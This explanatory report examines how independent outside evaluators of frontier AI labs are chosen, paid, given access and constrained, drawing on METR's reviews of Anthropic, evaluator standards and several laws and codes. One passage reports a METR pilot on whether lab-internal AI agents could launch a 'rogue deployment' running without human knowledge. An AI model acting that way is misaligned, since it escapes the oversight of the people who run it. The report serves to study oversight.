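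Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that the company could no longer learn much about the model's limits from them. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to the software around it, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who put the chance at 45 percent would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero.

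METR also thought the wording might lead staff to understate the model's abilities, because one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option for chances below 1 percent.

Five employees at first gave an answer higher than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR called this summary inaccurate because one of the five had never directly answered the question. It also worried that people might answer more reassuringly in conversation than in a survey, although it had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed these five hard.

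METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible sign that the model was automating a field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report.

METR (2026) published two versions of this review and directed readers to the first, which assessed the report as Anthropic had written it. The second allowed for corrections METR expected. Anthropic could have vetoed both versions but let them appear without redactions. A veto would have been awkward because Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report.

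METR and Anthropic disagreed again in November. Anthropic's public Risk Report in August had described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. According to Brinsa, METR was able to read a private version that was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

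Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for how much AI is speeding up its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argued that it already had. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

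METR can tell the public that Anthropic argued badly, miscounted a survey response or chose a misleading phrase. In both reviews, however, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, so nobody has yet seen what would happen if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to keep using.

### What METR held back

The best evidence for doubting METR's freedom comes from METR itself. In February and March 2026, it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to test whether AI agents inside those companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't make it hard to shut down.

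None of the four companies could veto the public report. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, discloses that each could leave without readers knowing, at any point before it approved the use of its private information. The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. The redactions removed some interesting supporting details that the report doesn't flag individually.

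METR writes that its work depends on "strong working relationships with companies" and that this affected its choices. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

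A commenter on METR's post took this to mean that METR had left out unflattering claims to protect its relationships. The commenter leaves out METR's explanation that the claims were weak and marginal, which would be good reasons for any author to cut them. Still, METR mentions the cuts while explaining how its relationships influenced the report, and it doesn't say that it also cut equally weak claims that flattered the companies. METR stands by its conclusions and wants future assessments to have clearer rules on disclosure.

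The terms have changed from one piece of work to the next:

| METR's publication | Anthropic's power over it | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|
| Review of research-automation risks, May 2026 | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Redaction, and silent exit before approving disclosures | Some supporting details, across the four companies |
| Review of misalignment risks, October 2026 | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
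| Assessment of AI-driven research, November 2026 | Redaction | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, under terms that predated the October announcement, and made minor changes after Anthropic commented.

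Anthropic removed a great deal from the assessment for which METR had the deepest access but nothing from the two reviews it could have vetoed, probably because the reviews contained fewer secrets. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a lab's control, since a lab has nothing to redact when the evaluator sees no confidential information.

METR can work without a lab's cooperation, but it then has far fewer models to choose from. Of the 15 model evaluations that METR lists, 12 were done in partnership with developers. The other three concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models with open weights.

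### The AEF-1 standard and the Forum's five conditions

Evaluators have tried to agree on terms so that each one doesn't have to negotiate alone. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI systems, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of 12 research organisations. Transluce's *Governance* page dates the Forum's standard, AEF-1, to 4 December 2025. The standard sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, its access to the system and the transparency of its work. It comes with a checklist that evaluators fill in themselves.

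Section 2.2 of AEF-1 bars the company whose system is being tested from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest clearly. The checklist includes, for instance, a question about whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. METR used the checklist for the *Frontier Risk Report* and the November assessment.

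In September 2026, after the heads of several leading AI companies had called for embedded evaluators, the Forum published an open letter on how such arrangements should work. More than 200 people have now signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Miles Brundage of AVERI and Micah Hill-Smith of Artificial Analysis. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

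1. Independence. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and no reward may depend on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses its conflicts of interest.
2. Different viewpoints. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree, both with one another and with the company's staff.
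3. Transparency. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. Protection from retaliation. A company should not punish an evaluator for unflattering conclusions, whether through lawsuits or by cutting off its income.
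5. Access. Evaluators should see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders, and should be able to talk to staff one to one.

METR takes no money from Anthropic, which is stricter than the letter's condition that payment not depend on the findings. Its access in this assessment fell short of the letter's conditions because Anthropic could decline METR's requests, although the arrangement Anthropic announced in October comes much closer.

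The redactions are harder to judge. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a broader standard than the letter's list of permitted reasons. Its actual reason, keeping rivals from speeding up, could count as protecting intellectual property or even public safety. But under the letter's terms, redactions should also expire, and METR's redaction notice gives no date for releasing the missing evidence.

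Anthropic is also working with the non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Having several evaluators helps with the second condition, as long as more than one of them examines the same question. Accenture would meet the first condition only if it did no other significant business with Anthropic, which would be hard for a large consulting firm. Under Anthropic's own criteria for independence, an evaluator should not hold equity in the company.

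### Bak-Coleman's objections

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the Forum's members are too close to the industry to call themselves independent. He describes a small world where the same people and donors keep appearing. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, and a METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce. He also argues that many of these groups grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its giving and has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

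People involved with the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. He read it and published a second critique on 3 December. Bak-Coleman (2026), *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has serious loopholes.

The checklist asks whether staff "simultaneously work for" the company or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, or who expects to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the scientific journal *PNAS*, which treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

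Bak-Coleman's clearest example is METR's November assessment. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist entry for simultaneous employment was, correctly, "No". Bak-Coleman knew about the talks because METR disclosed them alongside that answer. Section 2.4's general duty to disclose conflicts seems to cover job talks even though the specific question does not, but it relies on the evaluator to recognise the conflict. According to Bak-Coleman, the checklist for METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, doesn't mention that one contributor had recently left that company. A question about employment in the past few years would have required that disclosure.

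Disclosure also doesn't remove the incentive for a person hoping for a job at Anthropic to avoid annoying the company. METR could have moved that person to other work, though this might have been difficult in a team of about two and a half full-time staff.

Bak-Coleman is right that section 2.2 has a gap. It bars the company under test from controlling its evaluator but doesn't mention the company's rivals. As written, it would let OpenAI control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, provided that the evaluator disclosed any equity stake under section 2.4.

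His example is Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI announced it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar the arrangement. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and an investment alone doesn't establish control.

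The Forum's letter is stricter than its standard on who may own or govern an embedded evaluator. It says no frontier AI company should, which also rules out control by a rival of the host company. It doesn't say whether a small stake counts as ownership.

METR relies on donations instead of fees from labs, but a donor may own shares in a lab. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets donors keep such stakes undisclosed. Section 2.2 deals with control by the company being tested, so it wouldn't apply to a donor who merely owned some of that company's shares. Section 2.4, which requires evaluators to disclose relevant conflicts, might apply, but only if the evaluator knew about the shares and thought them relevant. The Forum's letter doesn't mention donors' investments.

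A donation from someone with shares in Anthropic is different from a payment by Anthropic, because the donor may care more about safety than about the shares, and may never discuss a particular evaluation with METR. But evaluators could easily answer the objection by asking large donors about their stakes in AI companies and publishing what they say. Readers could then decide how much the stakes mattered. Some laws and official codes address the larger question of who should pay evaluators.

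Bak-Coleman's last worry is that an evaluator may go easy on a lab so that the lab will invite it back, and he argues that AEF-1 cannot address this. METR's account of its pilot supports him more directly than any of his examples about jobs or shares, because METR says the need for good relationships influenced its process and its judgment calls.

The letter's protection from retaliation is the closest the Forum comes to an answer, but it deals mainly with lawsuits and funding. A lab unhappy with an evaluator could still choose another one the next year and give a plausible reason. A multi-year access contract that the lab couldn't end because of a bad report would help more than another line on a disclosure form, but the lab would have to agree to it or a government would have to require it.

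### Whether companies act on the findings

Even a completely independent evaluation may change nothing. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies respond to what outsiders find. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports, dated between March 2023 and August 2026, from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about leading models.

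Most findings don't call for a response, so the researchers narrowed them to 211 adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety policies. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

They found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented for 154 of the 179, or 86 percent. To count, a response had to be a concrete measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to attribute it explicitly to the finding. The researchers found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

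The 86 percent figure is an upper limit on how often companies failed to respond to serious problems, at least if the researchers found all the public responses, because they counted only responses that explicitly credited the outsider. A lab might announce a fix without giving that credit, or fix a flaw without announcing it, and companies have good reasons to keep some security fixes quiet.

Stephen Casper, the study's first-listed author, also signed the Forum's letter, so he had already publicly supported stronger outside evaluation. His study supports the Forum's members but also gives them reason for concern, since it suggests that more access and better reports won't be enough if nobody has to act on them.

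METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey after METR's May review. That would be a real response to outside criticism, but it wouldn't count under the study's definition, because correcting a sentence in a risk report is not a new safeguard.

The researchers recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes, like those in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. Companies could start by publishing a reply to each serious finding, even if only to explain why they disagree.

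## What laws and official codes require of an independent evaluator

METR negotiates its terms with Anthropic, so the terms have changed from one project to the next. A law or an official code can set such terms in advance for every lab it covers. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, the Illinois law SB 315, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence all call for outside evaluators. They differ widely in force and detail, but all let the lab choose its evaluator.

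The EU published its Code in July 2025 to give developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but it must still comply with the Act.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, requires yearly audits of developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York have similar laws without the audit requirement.

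President Trump and representatives of six AI companies signed an AI safety accord on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the two-page accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

| | EU Code of Practice | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers that sign | Developers above the computing and revenue thresholds | The six companies that signed |
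| When an outsider is needed | For each systemic risk of a new model, with two exceptions | Every year from January 2028 | Companies must hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| What the outsider does | Tests the model | Audits the company | Checks whether the company's controls work |
| Who chooses the outsider | The developer | The developer | The company |
| Who pays | Not fixed | The developer may pay, but not according to the result | Not fixed |
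| Access owed | Adequate access, information and time | All materials reasonably necessary | Not fixed |
| What the public gets | A summary of the developer's own report, where managing the risk requires it | A summary and a redacted audit report within 30 days | Nothing fixed |
| Penalty | None under the Code, but fines under the AI Act | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | None |

### Auditing a company and testing a model

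An auditor under SB 315 checks whether a developer has followed the law and its own rules. The developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, which abilities it would consider dangerous, what safeguards it applies and how it uses third parties to assess risks. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any serious departures and assesses the developer's internal controls, but is not required to run the model.

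Suppose a lab's framework promises that staff will ask each new model 200 questions about making pathogens, five times each. An auditor reads the logs and confirms that they did. An evaluator writes different questions, asks each one a hundred times, and finds that the model gives dangerous help. Both findings are correct, so the company passes its audit even though its model fails the evaluator's test.

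A model may do well on every safety test while its developer protects the weights poorly or runs a more capable version internally without monitoring it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its hardware and how it makes safety decisions, and not only the models it sells.

The EU Code calls for evaluators who test the model, while the accord calls for an "auditor or evaluator". Under the accord, a company could presumably hire either, and the two might do very different work.

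None of these rules covers the benchmark scores in a launch post. A lab that chose a test harness that raised its score on a coding benchmark would break none of them, though ordinary consumer-protection law might apply. The Illinois law comes closest because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That could cover a safety score in a model card, but the law excuses statements a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

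The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own association, says outside assessors can confirm a lab's findings, test the model with their own methods, or add expertise the lab lacks. An Illinois audit mostly confirms what the lab has done, while the EU Code calls for tests by people outside the lab. If a biologist helps the lab's team write better questions, the lab's test improves, but the result is still first-party. The Forum's members gain from calling all of these third-party assessment, so readers may want to ask which one a lab means.

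OpenAI, one of the Forum's founders, described its practice in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the results. It also reviews what they write for confidentiality and accuracy before publication. These are reasonable terms for a company to set for itself, but OpenAI can change them.

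### When the EU Code lets a developer go without

A developer that has signed the Code must have outsiders test a new model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. It can skip this if the model is at least as safe, for that risk, as a suitable model that has already gone through assessment. It can also skip this if it searched early but couldn't appoint anyone qualified. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and must explain to the EU's AI Office why it didn't use outside testers.

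The exception for developers who search for an evaluator and find no suitable one makes sense while there are few evaluators. But the developer runs the search and judges the applicants, and a developer that offered a low fee or insisted on a harsh confidentiality agreement might attract no suitable applicants. The main protection against this is that the developer must explain itself to the AI Office.

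Under the Code, a qualified evaluator needs expertise in the risk concerned, experience testing models and suitable information security. It must also agree to protect any confidential information it sees. Independence is harder to define. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes an independent evaluator as one free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". A strict reading could rule out any evaluator the developer pays.

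The AI Office is trying to turn this description into a scoring system. It presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026, attended by experts from 19 organisations. They asked for clearer criteria, including on how to score financial and management independence, the two areas where most existing evaluators have something to disclose. The Office had chosen participants partly for their experience in evaluating models, so many of them may later be scored under the system. This was hard to avoid because few other people know the work.

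A score for independence is more flexible than a ban, because an evaluator that had accepted free tokens could lose a few points, while one that the developer half owned would lose many. However, a high score for expertise could make up for a low one for independence unless each had its own minimum. The European Commission calls the proposal the AI Office's current view and says it may change.

### What Illinois and the accord ask of the auditor

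Under the Illinois General Assembly's rule, a developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and may not make the auditor's fee depend on the findings. The auditor must list the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain how it manages those conflicts.

This ban would stop Meta from hiring Scale AI, in which it has a 49 percent stake. But the ban covers only ties between a developer and its own auditor, so it would not by itself stop OpenAI, a direct competitor of Meta, from hiring Scale. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, has a similar gap.

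The law also doesn't define "financial interest". A firm that earned most of its income from advising a lab but owned no shares in it might argue that it had no such interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes the related problem of a firm that helps design a company's safety controls and then reports favourably on them. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and financial auditors' standards restrict this kind of self-review. Regulators or courts may have to decide whether those standards apply to AI safety.

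The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of leading models. A large accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists, and this arrangement will probably be common.

The accord requires an independent outsider, but Desai points out that it doesn't define who qualifies, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the criticism is still fair. Wheeler (2026) argues more broadly in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

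The accord's timetable, which the companies and the White House agreed in December, adds to the difficulty. Each company must hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 but has until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for its safety controls in place (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). An auditor could therefore start work a month before those standards exist, and it has no deadline for finishing.

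The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. This committee is the most promising part of the accord because it gives the auditor someone to report to other than the managers it is auditing. The arrangement would be stronger still if the committee also chose the auditor.

### How much the evaluator can see

An Illinois auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the law. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. This is a much firmer right than METR had at Anthropic, which could decline individual requests. But it covers what the auditor needs to check compliance, which doesn't clearly include running an unreleased model.

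The EU Code entitles evaluators to adequate access, information, time and other resources. Developers must get evaluators' express permission before storing or analysing the questions and answers from a test. This permission rule relies on agreement to address the same problem that the Gemini pilot addressed with a sealed computer.

The Code uses "appropriate" as a standard, which might mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes an access level for each of these meanings.

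| Level | What the evaluator gets | The Code's standard | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers only ("black box"), with minimal information | Best practice | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Some view of the model's internal workings ("grey box"), with substantial information | State of the art | A large jump in ability |
| AL3 | Full access, including the ability to retrain the model ("white box"), with comprehensive information | More innovative | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

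Extra access can make a test far more sensitive. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving a particular dangerous answer each time it is asked, an evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing that answer. With grey-box access, the evaluator can read the probability the model assigns to each word and calculate the chance of the answer without waiting for it to appear. This works only if the evaluator knows what answer to look for, as with a known recipe or a multiple-choice question.

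Black-box access also varies in quality. An evaluator may get a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, or may see its private reasoning, which helps show whether a model failed a task or declined to try. Evaluators also get different amounts of time. Charnock and colleagues describe a range from no time before release to more than 20 business days. In 2025 Britain's AISI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

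The researchers believe their levels match the Code's wording but acknowledge that the standards may change. It is slightly odd that "best practice" is the lowest level. If the AI Office accepted that reading, a lab could correctly describe ordinary black-box testing as best practice.

### AVERI's four levels of assurance

The confidence an audit deserves depends only partly on the auditor's access. In a paper led by AVERI, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, they rely less on those statements and cover more of the company.

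- AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and the researchers recommend it as a minimum for all leading developers.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a view of risk across the whole company. It is their near-term goal for the most advanced labs.
- AAL-3 goes further, but is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company, and is also not yet feasible.

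A company could pass an audit at a low assurance level because it was safe or because the auditor had believed a false statement. Printing the level on the report would at least let readers see how much the auditor had checked. METR's work at Anthropic seems to have had some features of AAL-2, such as interviews and access to confidential records, but it covered one question, and Anthropic supplied the main scores.

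The researchers also want a conclusion to expire when the facts behind it change. SB 315 requires one audit a year, but Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5 with version 5.1 in under three months, then released 5.2 in November. A yearly audit can still be useful for assessing things that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release, but it is much less useful for assessing the model customers are using by the time they read the audit.

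### What reaches the public

Illinois has the clearest publication rule. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must put a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may remove only what it must to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must keep the original and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why.

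However, the developer makes the redactions, and the law entitles the state to see only the redacted report. The state would struggle to detect excessive redactions unless the auditor complained, and the auditor may have signed a confidentiality agreement. Giving the attorney general the full report would fix this with little downside, especially because the law already exempts any full copies the state holds from freedom-of-information requests.

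Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and for the largest labs it is trivial. A lab would probably worry more about a public finding that it had broken the law than about the fine.

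Under the EU Code, the developer sends the AI Office a report on each model, along with any available reports from outside evaluators. The evaluators keep control over publishing their own findings. The public is entitled only to a summary of the developer's report, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Compared with Illinois, the Code may therefore give the regulator much more information and the public less.

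In Mascellino's account of the accord, the auditor reports to the board committee, which oversees any repairs. Mascellino does not mention a report to the public, so a company could keep its promise in full without publishing the auditor's report, even if it was damning.

### Who pays and who chooses

Illinois prohibits a developer from paying an auditor more for a good result, but the auditor may still want to be hired again. The developer appoints an auditor every year, so it can replace a strict one at the next appointment without breaking any contract.

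Financial auditors have long had the same problem. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for providing it with other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding debts that its audited accounts should have shown. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors chooses them, and an auditor can't sell most kinds of consulting to a company it audits. The law also created the PCAOB, a board funded by fees on listed companies, to inspect the auditors.

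These reforms helped, but some audits are still poor. In about 46 percent of the audits that the PCAOB reviewed in its 2023 inspections, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The board deliberately picks many difficult audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Financial auditors also have detailed accounting rules to check against and decades of practice, both of which AI auditors lack.

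In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors reported 7 percent of plants over the legal limit for particles in smoke, when the true share was 59 percent. In an experiment on a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

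The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the change in pay, the random assignment or the repeat measurements. Smoke is also easier to measure again than a lab's safety practices. But the result is strong evidence that auditors become more honest when the company they audit can no longer choose or reward them.

A similar arrangement could work for AI. Labs would pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue, and an outside body would assign the evaluators. The common industry fund proposed at the start covers the payments, but it would do less good if each lab could still pick its own evaluator. The fund's governors would also need some independence from the largest labs, which would provide most of the money and might expect a say in how to spend it.

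Public funding removes the commercial tie. It pays for CAISI and Britain's AISI, and it would suit tests whose results everyone can use. But governments have their own interests, as CAISI's work on DeepSeek showed, and their budgets can change with an election. Charitable donations avoid both problems but depend on a few donors, some of whom may own shares in labs.

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. They also want a waiting period for staff who move between auditors and labs in either direction, which would deal with the job talks that METR disclosed. They propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which would be subject to this oversight but would also gain from the extra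 demand for audits.

The example of financial auditing suggests that a lab paying its evaluator does less harm when the lab's managers don't choose the evaluator and someone checks the evaluator's work. Under all of the current rules, the lab chooses its evaluator. None of the rules sets up a body to inspect evaluators, though the EU's scoring system might develop into one.

### The case against strict rules

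The strongest practical objection to strict independence rules is that there are too few qualified evaluators. The AI Office selected only 20 organisations for its workshop after a public call. A rule against anyone who had recently worked at a lab, accepted its tokens or advised it would probably exclude several of the best evaluators. Many people who know how leading models work learned it at a lab, so requiring long waiting periods could result in independent auditors who miss serious problems.

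But the shortage is partly due to low demand, because firms won't train staff for audits that nobody has to buy. Illinois gives developers and auditors about 18 months between the law's signing and the first audits. The companies that signed the accord have known since September that they would need an evaluator, but they didn't set the deadline until December, about four weeks before it fell. Desai describes one attempt to combine existing skills, in which the American accountants' institute and an AI insurance firm offer a standard review of a company's controls along with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

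Security is a more serious worry at higher levels of access. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who can read a model's word probabilities may be able to work out details of its size and design. An evaluator given a version that never refuses requests could misuse it, and one who works for several labs might accidentally carry one lab's methods to another. They recommend temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and software that lets evaluators run advanced tests without receiving the weights. These measures, many of which other industries already use, would reduce the risk, but no one could undo a leak of a leading model's weights.

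All this takes time from staff who could be working on safety, and a long evaluation can delay a release. The researchers reply that companies often invite outside assessors when no law requires it, so the benefits might outweigh the drawbacks. But a company that volunteers can choose the evaluator, the questions and the timing. Its willingness to be evaluated on its own terms doesn't show that it would benefit overall from stricter ones, although everyone else may well benefit.

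Desai warns that expensive assurance could shut out smaller developers, which is a good reason for Illinois's revenue threshold. But because the audit requirement depends on the developer's revenue and the computing used, not on what the model can do, a small company that trained a very dangerous model would be exempt.

Detailed rules can also become outdated. A 2025 law that named particular benchmarks might well have included SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI abandoned the next year. Illinois avoided this problem by leaving the methods to auditors and "best practices". That flexibility is useful, but in a field with few settled practices, it lets the first auditors, whom the labs will have chosen, define the standard.
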